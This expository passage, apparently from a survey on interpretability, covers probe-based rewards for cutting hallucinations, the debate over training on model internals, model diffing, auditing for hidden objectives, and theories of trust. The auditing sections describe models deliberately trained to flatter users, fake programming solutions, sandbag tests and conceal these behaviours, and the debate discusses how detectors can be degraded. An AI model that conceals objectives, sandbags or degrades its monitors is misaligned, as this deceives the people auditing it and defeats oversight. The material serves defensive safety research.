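During training, the model writes 32 responses to each flagged claim. A frozen copy of the original Gemma first reads them as text. An illegible response earns −0.2, and a vague one, or one that doesn't do what it set out to do, earns 0. The probes score the rest:

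R_correct = clip(p_fixed)

R_retract = 0.65 × clip(p_retracted − λ)

Here p is the probability of success according to the relevant probe, and "clip" keeps the value between 0.1 and 0.95. (A correction that fails a stricter test of how specific it is can't earn more than 0.65.) The number λ stops the model from retracting everything, which is easier than finding the right answer. It changes during training by the rule

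λ_new = λ + 0.2 (r̂ − 0.4),

where r̂ is the share of responses that retract. If half of them do, λ rises by 0.02 and retracting pays slightly less. Training then makes the responses that beat their group's average more likely.

These rules favour guessing at a correction over retracting. Even with λ at 0, a retraction that the probe rates 90% likely to succeed earns 0.585, less than a specific correction rated at 60%. A developer of a medical system might prefer rules that favour retraction.

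### How much came from training

The team's headline result is a 58% reduction in hallucinations on 999 test prompts, measured with the probes still running while the trained model answers. The table breaks down the reduction for several versions of the system, as a percentage of the original model's false claims. Some figures are calculated from the team's full results, and rows may not add up exactly because of rounding.

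| Version | Fewer false claims in the model's own writing | Effect of inserted corrections on later text | Flagged claims put right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, with probes | 0 | 26 | 5 | 31 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, with probes | −1 | 33 | 8 | 39 |
| Probe rewards, without probes | 10 | – | – | 10 |
| Probe rewards, with probes | 10 | 35 | 12 | 57 |
| Probe rewards, with probes, best of 32 responses | 10 | 35 | 13 | 58 |

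The probes cut false claims by 31% without any training, while a model trained this way but released without the probes would make only 10% fewer. Training was still worthwhile alongside the probes, since it added 26 percentage points to the reduction they achieved alone. The 10% reduction is a side effect, because the reward scored only the model's responses to flagged claims, not the text in which it made those claims.

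Leaving the corrections in the answer helped most. The model makes fewer false claims after a passage in which it corrects itself, possibly because the passage prompts it to be careful or because later claims no longer build on the mistake.

The answers still contained many errors. The original model made about 17.5 false claims per answer. With the full system, about seven false claims out of roughly 59 claims remained uncorrected. The probes caught 56% of the false claims. The model fixed 22% of those it was caught making, properly retracted 36% and mishandled the other 42%.

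Training also made the model worse at keeping true claims that the probes wrongly flagged, of which there was about one per answer. The original model kept 29% to 44% of these claims, but the trained model kept almost none. This isn't surprising, because the rules give no reward for keeping a claim, and the probes that supplied the reward were trained only on responses to false claims. The 58% figure already accounts for this damage, but a user would still see a correct statement followed by a retraction or a wrong correction.

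Other side effects were small. Without inserted corrections, the model made about as many claims as before, so it hadn't just become vaguer. Its score on the MMLU exam questions fell from 69.2 to 67.2, and other benchmarks moved by a point or less. In about 3% of answers with inserted corrections, the model made a mistaken retraction early on and then kept denying any knowledge of the subject it had been asked about.

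### Comparison with other sources of reward

Prasad and colleagues estimate that the first 300 training steps would have cost at least $344,064 if Gemini with web search had supplied the reward. The probes cost $3,818, about 90 times less, but that excludes the labels used to train the reward probes. Gemini graded about 660,000 corrections and retractions to produce those labels, which comes to roughly $23,000 at the same price per search. With the labels included, the probes were still about 13 times cheaper on a first run, and a second run could reuse them.

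The team also tested whether Gemma's grades of its own text could provide the same information. They had the original model write 256 responses to each flagged claim and chose one. A single response, without any selection, dealt properly with 17% of the claims that really were false. Choosing the response Gemma rated highest on a scale of 1 to 10 raised this to 22%, and using the probes to choose raised it to 34%.

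This suggests that the activations contain information that the model doesn't use when someone asks it directly. Goodfire's summary of *Features as Rewards* gives possible reasons. The prompt may not make clear that the task calls for accuracy, since people also ask the model for fiction. Earlier training may have rewarded fluent, confident answers. Or the part of the model that checks facts may have little influence on the part that writes.

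But the comparison is uneven, because the probes were trained on hundreds of thousands of Gemini's grades, while the Gemma that graded itself had only a prompt. A fairer comparison would use a copy of Gemma fine-tuned on the same grades to score text, which is how developers usually build a reward model. A commenter in an online discussion of this kind of training pointed out that such a model is almost a probe, since it typically computes its score from the last layer's activations with a single linear formula.

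### SparseRM

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SparseRM*, do compare scorers that read activations with fine-tuned reward models. Their scorer learns from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. It takes the activation vector z at each answer's last token and runs it through an SAE. For every feature j, the team computes

∇_j = μ_j(preferred) − μ_j(rejected),

where μ_j is the share of answers in which the feature is active. They keep the 128 features with the highest values and the 128 with the lowest. To score a new answer, they compute the inner product of z with each feature's direction in the SAE's decoder, and a small network turns the resulting 256 numbers into a score s. Training minimises

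max(0, γ − (s_preferred − s_rejected)),

which is zero once the preferred answer leads by at least γ.

Liu and colleagues used the scores to filter data for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which is simpler than using them as a reward in reinforcement learning. A model writes a good and a bad answer to each question. The researchers discard any pair in which the supposedly good answer scores lower, then train on the rest with DPO. The table gives accuracies in percent for Gemma-2-9B. The first two columns of numbers show how often the scorer picked the preferred answer, and the last two show the model's accuracy after DPO.

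| Scorer | Scorer, safety | Scorer, truthfulness | Trained model, safety | Trained model, truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 78.1 | 62.0 |
| Standard fine-tuned reward model | – | – | 78.7 | 62.5 |
| Random directions | 93.0 | 90.7 | – | – |
| Raw activations | 94.7 | 93.6 | 78.7 | 64.9 |
| Chosen SAE directions | 94.4 | 93.6 | 79.9 | 65.2 |

A small scorer that reads activations did at least as well here as a fine-tuned reward model, with under 1% as many trained parameters. This is useful for a developer who has only about a thousand labelled pairs.

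The SAE's contribution is much less clear. Random directions scored within three points of the chosen ones, and raw activations did as well as the chosen ones. After DPO, the SAE version scored 1.2 points higher on safety than the raw version, but with a test set of 1,000 pairs, each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points. Liu and colleagues think the SAE directions cope better with text unlike the training data. They may be right, but these differences are too small to show it. As with SAERL, the method doesn't require anyone to know what the 256 directions mean.

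Maximising a feature that correlates with success may not increase success. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* (2026) reports an experiment on a model that controls a simulated robot. Some of the model's SAE features tracked the stage of the task and were associated with success in a small pilot. Choosing actions that scored higher on these features was easy but didn't make the robot succeed more often.

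### Whether a probe can be both reward and evidence

Suppose a probe for false claims flags 15 in an average answer before training and three afterwards (these numbers are invented). The model may be making fewer false claims, or the probe may have become worse at detecting them. The developer can't tell which from the probe's readings, because training rewarded any change that lowered them.

A developer might want to build users' trust by telling them that a probe found few signs of fabrication in the model's answers. That is reasonable evidence if the probe had no part in training. But if the same probe supplied the reward, we would expect a low reading whether or not the model had improved.

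In *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz turned this objection into a rule that developers may train on a model's final output, but never on how the model reached it or on a tool for reading that process. People use such tools to detect misbehavior, and in his view training on them destroys that ability where it is most needed.

One reply is to compute the reward on a frozen copy of the model. Prasad and colleagues did this, so their reward has the form

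R(x, y) = g(h₀(x, y)),

where h₀ gives the activations of the original model as it reads prompt x and response y, and g is the probe. The model in training can affect the reward only through the words it writes. It gains nothing by representing the same words differently.

The probes still worked after training. The one that detects false claims caught 62% of them in the original model's answers and 61% in the trained model's answers, where it read the trained model's own activations. But this probe only selected claims for the model to respond to, and the reward gave the model no incentive to evade it.

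The two probes that supplied the reward are a harder case. When they picked the best of 32 responses, about 55% of the correctly flagged claims were fixed or properly retracted, whether the probes read the original model's activations or the trained model's. The probes could therefore still rank responses, but this doesn't rule out that their scores had become too high overall. The team also acknowledges that training beyond 360 steps might change the result. Even with a frozen copy, as with any learned reward, a response can score well without being right.

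A developer can also keep separate tools for evaluation. In the essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), Goodfire's chief scientist, Thomas McGrath, suggests using tools that take little compute, such as SAEs, during training and saving slower, more thorough ones for a final test before release. He admits that this is still hypothetical and that the tools can only be so independent. The most successful ones so far all rest on the same assumption about how models represent concepts, so training that made one unreliable could do the same to others.

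Checks by outside graders are the most convincing of the replies. The 58% figure comes from Gemini with web search, so it doesn't depend on trusting the probes. (Gemini also labelled the probes' training data, so its mistakes could count as successes, though the team checked more than 500 examples by hand.) But this kind of check works only for facts that someone can look up. A web search can't show whether a model gave an answer for the right reasons, which is where a developer would most want a reliable probe.

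### The debate over training on internals

The argument intensified in February 2026, when Goodfire published McGrath's essay. In *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, Benson (2026) asked whether the plan was a case of the forbidden technique, since optimising against any interpretability tool eventually degrades it. McGrath had already conceded that simple ways of training against a probe ruin it, but he argued that methods that work with the ordinary training process, instead of blocking what the model learns from the data, had held up so far in Goodfire's experiments.

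Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and worked on concept ablation fine-tuning, defends this research in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training* (2026). He argues that all training optimises some proxy for what the developer wants, and that no principle makes it fine to optimise behaviour but wrong to optimise internals. Some goals may also be much easier to specify in terms of the model's internals, such as good behaviour that doesn't depend on the model knowing it is being watched.

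The best answer to him came in a comment under the post, which said that the important thing is to have a detector that is never used in training. Developers already train heavily on behaviour, so a model's good behaviour in tests is weak evidence about how it will act elsewhere. Its internals are one of the few independent sources of evidence left. If developers train on those too, the tools for reading them could stop working, and the readings would not show it.

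Nanda takes this concern seriously, and his position is narrower than his title might suggest. He doesn't know whether the practice would be good for the most advanced models. He worries more about methods that keep retraining the probe as the model changes, because they may produce a model that no probe can read. If the probe is frozen, the developer can probably train a new one afterwards. He also expects less harm from uses such as improving coding style than from attempts to train away deception.

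*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* (2025) proposes that developers run their safety evaluations on the model from before this kind of training and make that version as widely available as the new one. That would protect the tools, but the results would describe only the old version, and people could still choose the new one.

The case for training on a model's internal state seems stronger when the goal is to reduce invented facts, because anyone can check the results against known facts, as Prasad and colleagues did. For deception or hidden motives, the critics currently have the better argument. The evidence that probes still work after being used in training comes mainly from one 12-billion-parameter model and one kind of error, and a failure would be much harder to notice. Nanda replies that nobody yet has a lie detector he would trust, so developers may have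 less to lose than the critics think. But that is also a reason not to train on the better detectors researchers hope to build until someone has tested how training affects them.

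## Inspecting what fine-tuning changed

A developer deciding whether to release a fine-tuned model can check its score on the task, but a test measures only what its designer thought to measure. Some of the models in the emergent misalignment experiments answered standard questions normally and misbehaved mainly when the prompt mentioned fishing or asked for Python formatting. Researchers have therefore developed ways to compare a model before and after fine-tuning without deciding in advance what to look for. They call this model diffing.

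### Comparing the answers

The simplest approach is to compare what the two models write. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) tests two ways of doing this, both using the models' answers to the same 1,000 prompts from real users. The first uses a language model to list the differences between each pair of answers, and the differences that recur become hypotheses, such as "the tuned model gives more dangerous advice". The second runs all the answers through a separate model with an SAE, and the features whose frequency differs most between the two sets become the hypotheses. The paper then checks the hypotheses on 500 new prompts.

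The two methods did about equally well. Both detected that a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice had started giving harmful advice, although this appeared in only 3.4% of the answer pairs. Someone who read 50 random pairs would have had about an 18% chance of seeing no examples of it. Only the method without an SAE detected that the tuned model's average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68. The methods also found undocumented differences between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. For example, the newer version used tables in 13.9% of its answers, up from 0.7% in the older one.

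Both methods failed on a Gemma model that other researchers had fine-tuned to assume its user is a woman. The assumption never appeared in the answers to these prompts, so comparing the answers could not have found it. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals might have revealed it, though they didn't test this.

### Subtracting the activations

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (October 2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, used a very simple internal comparison. They ran the original and the tuned model on 10,000 samples of ordinary text that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. For each of the first five token positions j, they took the activations at the middle layer and computed

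δ_j = average of (h_tuned,j − h_original,j).

This average is meaningful, though there is no obvious reason to expect it to be. After fine-tuning teaches a model some false facts about cakes, its activations change in a consistent way on the opening words of random web pages, and the change is related to baking.

The team interpreted the difference in two ways. First, they translated it into words by inserting a scaled copy of δ into the model while it read a prompt of repeated words, so that the model would output the word that best matched the vector. For the financial-advice model, the top words included "stocks", "options" and "investments". Depending on the model and the type of fine-tuning, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the training data.

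The second was steering. They added αδ to the tuned model's activations while it answered 20 ordinary prompts, using the largest α that kept the text coherent. When they asked the financial-advice model for a clean joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began, "Triple the risk to make returns?"

They tested this on 33 fine-tuned models, built from seven open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six had learned bad advice that causes emergent misalignment, six had learned to give hints about a secret word, and one had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers. GPT-5 acted as an investigator and wasn't told the training topic. It received the decoded words and the steered answers, and could then send a limited number of prompts to both models. A competing investigator received only ordinary answers to the same 20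 prompts, but could send more prompts. Another language model graded the final guesses from 1 to 5.

| Investigator | Prompts allowed | Models with a grade of 2 or more | Models with a grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

This is a large advantage over the best method that doesn't examine the model's internals. However, a grade of 2 usually meant naming the broad topic, such as cake baking, which the developer who fine-tuned the model already knows. The developer wants to find lessons that nobody intended to teach, and the evidence that the method can find them is thinner. In three of the six models with emergent misalignment, the activation differences alone showed that something was wrong with the data or the behaviour. The method looks more useful for someone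 who receives a fine-tuned model from elsewhere and wants to know what it was trained on.

Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, the model can lower its loss by always leaning towards cakes, whatever the text. To test this, they set the tuned model's activation along δ back to the original model's value:

h′ = P h_original + (I − P) h_tuned, with P = δδᵀ / ‖δ‖².

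Multiplying by P keeps only the part of a vector that lies along δ. The change made all three models tested worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. It made the Qwen and Llama models better on ordinary text, as one would expect if they had overfitted. The Gemma model got slightly worse on ordinary text, but it also did so with unrelated directions.

Making the training data less uniform reduced the traces. Adding 4,000 samples of ordinary pretraining text to 40,000 documents weakened them substantially, and with equal amounts of each, the investigators' average grade no longer exceeded 2. The drawback was that models learned the false facts less well, especially a 1-billion-parameter Llama.

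Minder and colleagues warn that narrowly fine-tuned models, which researchers often use to test interpretability tools, may be much easier to read than models in real use. Adapting a model to a whole field left fewer traces than narrow fine-tuning, and the general training that turns a base model into a chat assistant left few or none. A developer who fine-tunes on varied data should therefore not expect a 91% success rate, and shouldn't take the absence of a trace as evidence that the model learned nothing unwanted.

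### The same behaviour with different traces

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) examined this warning more systematically. A model organism is a model that researchers train to show a particular behaviour so that they can study it or test tools on it. The team built 61 of them from two open models with about a billion parameters each. The behaviours were harmless: believing false facts about cakes, preferring Italian food and bringing up submarines in military conversations. The team used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models trained for the same behaviour showed it about equally often.

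The models still differed greatly in how easy they were to interpret. An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, led an investigator to the right behaviour in 41.1% of attempts on average. The average was 10.8% when the team mixed the behaviour into the preference data from the model's original training instead of adding it at the end. Mixing it in is probably closer to how a real model picks up an unwanted behaviour. The team also trained new models on the outputs of the first ones, and the average for these was 16.3%. SAEs gave so little valid signal that the team left them out of the main results.

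*How to train your model organism* (2026) reports results on mixing that disagree with those of Minder and colleagues. In eight comparisons, adding an equal amount of unrelated data substantially lowered the oracle's accuracy in two, substantially raised it in two and left it about the same in four. Both teams' results could be right, because they used different tools and mostly different behaviours. But their practical advice conflicts. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible to make such models realistic, while *How to train your model organism* recommends against mixing in chat data and suggests averaging the weights with the original model's instead.

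Szablewski and colleagues also found that the best results generally required access to the original model. They see this as a serious limitation because auditors often have no suitable earlier version for comparison. It is less of a problem for developers who fine-tuned the model themselves and still have the original.

In nearly all of these tests, researchers planted the behaviours, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether tools that find planted behaviours also help with those that arise naturally.

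### One dictionary for two models

Subtraction compresses everything fine-tuning did into a few average vectors. A crosscoder tries to separate the changes. It is an SAE that researchers train on both models at once, so that each feature has one activation f_j for a given text but two directions, one per model:

ĥ_original = Σ f_j d_j^original + b^original

ĥ_tuned = Σ f_j d_j^tuned + b^tuned.

If a feature matters only in the tuned model, its direction in the original model should shrink to nothing. Researchers measure this with

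Δ_j = ½ [1 + (‖d_j^tuned‖ − ‖d_j^original‖) / max(‖d_j^tuned‖, ‖d_j^original‖)],

which is ½ when the two directions are equally long and 1 when the original model's direction has length zero. A feature with a value near 1 looks like something the model learned during fine-tuning.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (April 2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that many of these "new" features are not new. They trained crosscoders on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version and traced the problem to the penalty that keeps features sparse. In the original design, the penalty is

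Σ f_j (‖d_j^original‖ + ‖d_j^tuned‖).

The crosscoder can make a shared concept look exclusive to the tuned model in two ways. If the concept is weaker in the original model, training may push that model's direction to zero, because this lowers the penalty by more than it raises the reconstruction error. The crosscoder may also split the concept into two features, one for each model. Suppose the concept has an activation of 2 and a direction of length 1 in each model. The penalty is 2 × (1 + 1) = 4 for one shared feature and 2 × (1 + 0) + 2 × (0 + 1) = 4 for two separate ones. Because the penalties are equal, training may produce the separate features, and the tuned model's feature then looks like a concept that the original lacks.

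To detect these errors, the team took each apparently new feature and looked for the multiple β that makes βf_j d_j^tuned fit the original model's activations best. They did the same for the tuned model and computed

ν_j = β_original / β_tuned.

A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the tuned model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. Computing the ratio separately for the part of the activation that the crosscoder reconstructs and the part it misses shows which of the two errors occurred. The original kind of crosscoder produced 3,176 features that seemed to belong only to the chat model, but most of them failed this check.

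Replacing the penalty with a rule called BatchTopK fixed this problem. BatchTopK keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features across a batch of text. It doesn't push useful directions to zero, and it discourages splitting a concept in two because that takes up an extra one of the limited places. Most of the apparently new features then passed the check, and many also made sense to a reader. One was active when the user stated something false, and another when the user asked about the model's own experiences, as in "When were you scared?"

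The team also tested whether the features affect behaviour. They added features to the original model's activations, passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how close the output came to the chat model's own. Near the start of an answer, the half of the features with the highest Δ closed 50% of the gap between the two models, while the half with the lowest Δ closed 6%. With the original penalty, Δ did not help identify the features that mattered.

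All the features together closed 78% of the gap near the start of an answer. Over whole answers they closed 59%, slightly less than the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct did. A developer who reads only the features could therefore miss at least as much of the change as they find. The method also cannot distinguish a feature the model learned during fine-tuning from an old one that it now uses in different situations.

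Crosscoders also have trouble with narrow fine-tuning. The changes are small, so leaving them out hardly affects the reconstruction, and training spends its features on what the two models share. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, reserved 80% of the dictionary for differences and added a term to the loss that rewards predicting the difference itself:

‖(h_tuned − h_original) − Σ f_j (d_j^tuned − d_j^original)‖²,

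where the sum covers only the reserved features. They tested it on ten model organisms with 1 to 9 billion parameters and inspected the top three features in each. In every case they report finding features that changed the trained behaviour when they steered with them. The strongest feature for one kind of emergent misalignment responded to sexualised text, role-play, manipulation and cryptocurrency, a mixture they labelled a toxic persona.

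This crosscoder is clearly better than earlier ones, but it only matched plain subtraction, and it needed about 200 million tokens of training text for each pair of models. For a narrowly tuned model, subtraction is the better place to start. The crosscoder makes more sense when the developer wants to steer or remove one particular change, or when fine-tuning was broad and its effects don't all point in the same direction.

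### Reusing SAEs and probes on the tuned model

A developer may already have an SAE or a probe for the original model. If fine-tuning mostly strengthens existing circuits, these tools should keep working on the fine-tuned model.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on a base model often work on its chat version too. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* reports tests on the middle layers of Mistral-7B and a small Qwen model. The researchers replaced the chat model's activations with an SAE's reconstruction of them and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. For Mistral, the loss rose from 1.70 to 1.80 with the base model's SAE and to 1.78 with one trained on the chat model. The base model's SAE explained 60.9% of the variance in the activations, compared with 69.2% for the chat model's own.

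These figures exclude unusually large activations, under 1% of the total, which the transferred SAEs couldn't reconstruct and which caused errors further on. The transfer failed altogether for the first version of Gemma 2B. A low average error also doesn't guarantee that the SAE captures what fine-tuning added, since a rare new behaviour would hardly affect the average.

Probes trained on base models often work on the instruction-tuned versions, according to earlier evidence cited in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026). The paper finds that these probes also transfer to distilled models, which learn from another model's outputs, even though the relevant directions have moved. In the *Features as Rewards* experiment, the original model's probe for false claims also worked about as well on the trained model.

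A probe's accuracy also depends on which token position it reads. *Represented but misread* (2026) looked at how well models represent the authorship of a text. Probes trained on the base model still worked after post-training at the tokens of the text itself, but they did less well at the position where the model forms its answer. The information there had partly become harder for any probe to read. Even probes trained afresh on each version of the model did worse after post-training in four of six model families, on at least one set of texts. The drops were between 0.38 and 0.90 in d′, which measures how far apart a probe's readings for two groups are, in standard deviations.

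A developer should therefore test an old probe on labelled examples from the tuned model before relying on it. If the probe has become worse, training a new one takes little compute. Replacing an SAE takes much more; the SAEs for Qwen took a week of computing per layer.

### Auditing for hidden behaviour

The investigations so far looked for behaviour that the model had not been trained to hide. Marks and colleagues made the problem harder in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to give the kinds of answers that reward models score highly, then trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams tried to find out what was wrong without knowing the objective, and three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

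This experiment is often cited as a success for interpretability, but its three successes can't show how much the internal tools contributed, because the experiment used a mix of techniques. Szablewski and colleagues describe teams identifying the objective by inspecting SAE features. Among other techniques, the experiment also included having the model write the user's next message and having it continue raw text, neither of which requires reading activations. Sheshadri and colleagues give more direct evidence that outputs may not be enough. They report that in a later auditing game, auditors without internal access could not identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

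*AuditBench* makes the comparison on a larger scale. Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or faking solutions to programming problems. Some models learned the behaviour from chats that demonstrated it, and others from documents that described it. The team then trained every model not to confess, either by having it imitate evasive answers or by a stricter method that also penalised confessions. The 14 behaviours, with two methods at each stage, gave 56 models.

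The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and had at most one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The team did 16 runs for each model and tool.

With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools used a second language model to write many varied prompts and collect the results. The success rate was 58.0% when the target continued raw text from these prompts, 53.2% when it wrote the user's messages, and 51.6% when the tool supplied the first words of the target's reply. These tools require control over the raw prompt, which users of ordinary chat products don't have, but they don't require access to activations.

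The five internal tools were two kinds of steering, an SAE, an activation oracle and a method that decodes activations into words. They helped only with models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had learned to hide it by imitation, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models trained on demonstrations with the same kind of concealment, the rate stayed at about 34%. For the models with the stricter training, the tools lowered it by almost four percentage points. Steering towards honesty was harmful overall, with a success rate of 22.3%, because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which misled the investigator.

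Some tools succeeded on particular models in ways that the averages don't show. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. With chat alone, the investigator found this in one run out of 16. With an SAE, it found features related to AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and succeeded in eight. The activation oracle raised this to 14, though two of the prompt-only tools reached 15. Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and none of the internal tools helped the investigator find this. But when the model had to write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 runs out of 16.

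The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, sometimes failed to use evidence that an internal tool had provided. For the model that faked programming solutions, the SAE showed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A stronger model or a human specialist might have done better, so these results partly reflect the investigator's ability.

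Differences in tools, models and competing investigators may explain why *Narrow Finetuning* reported a 91% success rate while internal tools did poorly in *AuditBench*. None of the five internal tools in *AuditBench* subtracted the original model's activations, although this was possible because Llama 3.3 70B is public. The *AuditBench* models were also trained to hide their behaviour, and those that learned from demonstrations saw an equal number of ordinary conversations, which may have weakened the traces of fine-tuning. The chat-only investigator in *Narrow Finetuning* had no second model to write prompts for it, which was the kind of help that worked best in *AuditBench*. Nobody has yet compared activation subtraction with the best prompting tools on the same hard models.

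The prompting tools are a sensible first step for a developer because they did best on average and anyone who has the model can use them. Subtracting activations takes little enough effort to add whenever the original model is available. If neither finds anything, that is weak evidence that the model is safe. On the most strictly trained models, which had learned from demonstrations, investigators succeeded in only 22.2% of runs across all tools, and no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

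## Deciding what would justify a user's trust

A developer who has tested and inspected a model still has to give its users a reason to rely on it. A doctor who reads a model's summary of a patient's notes can't repeat the inspection, and often doesn't have time to read all the notes. Researchers disagree about what would give the doctor good enough reason to trust the summary.

### Matching trust to the system

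Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, reviewed research on trust between people and research on machines such as autopilots and factory controllers. They argue that trust matters when people depend on a system, the situation is uncertain, and they are vulnerable. Too much trust can be dangerous. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew didn't intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Too little trust leaves good machines unused, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers.

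Trust should therefore match what the system can do, but a match on average isn't enough. Suppose a model summarises 100 sets of patient notes and gets 72 of the 80 routine cases right, but only 8 of the 20 cases of rare disease. A doctor who expects 80% of all summaries to be right is well calibrated overall. But if the doctor expects 80% in both groups, that trust has poor resolution, because it is the same for routine cases, where the model is right 90% of the time, as for rare diseases, where it is right 40% of the time. Lee and See also want trust to be specific, meaning that it follows the ability of each function and changes when that ability changes.

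A user's trust can rest on three kinds of information: how well the system has performed, how it works, and what its designers built it to do. The dispute over interpretability is mostly about whether good performance is enough to justify trust when the user doesn't know how the system works.

### Trust caused by trustworthiness

Trust can match a system's ability by accident. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who trusts a model because its interface looks good. A developer with a large budget may produce both a good interface and an accurate model, so this user will often be right. But if someone made the model worse and left the interface alone, the user would trust it just as much.

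This user's trust isn't justified, because the model's trustworthiness doesn't cause it. Jacovi and colleagues call justified trust "warranted". To test for it, an experimenter measures users' trust, makes the model better or worse, and measures their trust again. The more their trust changes, the more of it was warranted. Jacovi and colleagues also argue that trust always concerns a particular "contract", such as never leaving a drug allergy out of a summary. A model can keep one contract and break another, so asking whether people trust a model is too vague.

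The test must be applied carefully when trust comes from published results. Suppose a doctor trusts the model because, in a hospital's tests, it included 99% of allergies. If someone damages the model tomorrow, the doctor's trust won't change until new results appear. The trust can still be warranted, since a worse model would have done worse in the tests. But if the developer updates the model and keeps advertising the old results, those results no longer depend on the quality of the model the doctor is using.

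Jacovi and colleagues distinguish this kind of trust, which comes from a model's behaviour, from trust that comes from seeing how the model reasons. The second kind requires the user to understand the reasoning correctly and to know already what counts as good reasoning about the task. A patient could follow every step of a small decision tree for chemotherapy doses and still not know whether the steps were sensible.

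### The case for a tested record

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue that doctors can be justified in believing the output of a black box, a system whose workings nobody can follow. Under their view, computational reliabilism, a doctor is justified in believing that a computer-generated chemotherapy dose is right if the system that produced it gives trustworthy results most of the time. The evidence for this can include comparisons with known answers and experimental data, checks that a result isn't an artefact of the model, past successes and failures, and expert judgement.

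Doctors often use treatments that they know work but can't fully explain. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. Doctors have also harmed patients by trusting plausible explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed the theory was false. If a hospital chooses a less accurate model because it is easier to understand, more patients may get a wrong diagnosis.

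Durán and Jongsma also object to using a second program to explain the first. The user then needs a reason to believe that the second program, which may be just as hard to inspect, describes the first one correctly. This is a good argument against trusting untested explanations. It is much weaker once researchers have tested the explanation method, because anyone who accepts a good record as grounds for trusting a diagnosis should also accept it as grounds for trusting an explanation.

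Their position still gives understanding some role. They say that reliabilism doesn't require transparency, but later call transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing that a black box is reliable, and they don't explain how the two claims fit together. They also say that a justified belief isn't enough to justify acting on it. If a reliable algorithm predicts that a premature baby is likely to develop an infection, two doctors may both accept the prediction, but one may give antibiotics immediately while the other waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects.

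### The case for models people can understand

Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) argues that, from the start, developers should build models people can understand. Her rule, as *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) summarises it, is that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model has similar accuracy.

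Rudin objects that any explanation built afterwards for a black-box model must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, the user can't tell whether the current case is in the other 10%. Even an explanation that closely matches the model's predictions can misrepresent how the model makes them. For example, a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal record may give predictions that correlate with race. A second model could reproduce those predictions using race, which could lead users to conclude wrongly that the original model used race too.

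She also argues that black boxes are often unnecessary. COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use to predict re-arrest, takes more than 130 inputs. Rudin reports that a model with three rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, is equally accurate. The shorter model also leaves less room for clerical mistakes. If each of 130 inputs has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake is

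1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73.

A judge can also see what a short model leaves out. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

Her evidence on accuracy comes mainly from tables of meaningful data, such as ages and past convictions. Nobody has a three-rule model that summarises patient notes, so her rule would probably permit a language model for that. But her objection to explanations still applies, for example to circuit diagrams that researchers trace in a replacement model. A developer can't present such a diagram to users as the model's actual reasoning without testing it first.

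### The pneumonia models

The best-known example in this dispute comes from a project in the mid-1990s, which Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) describe in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks made the best predictions. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor.)

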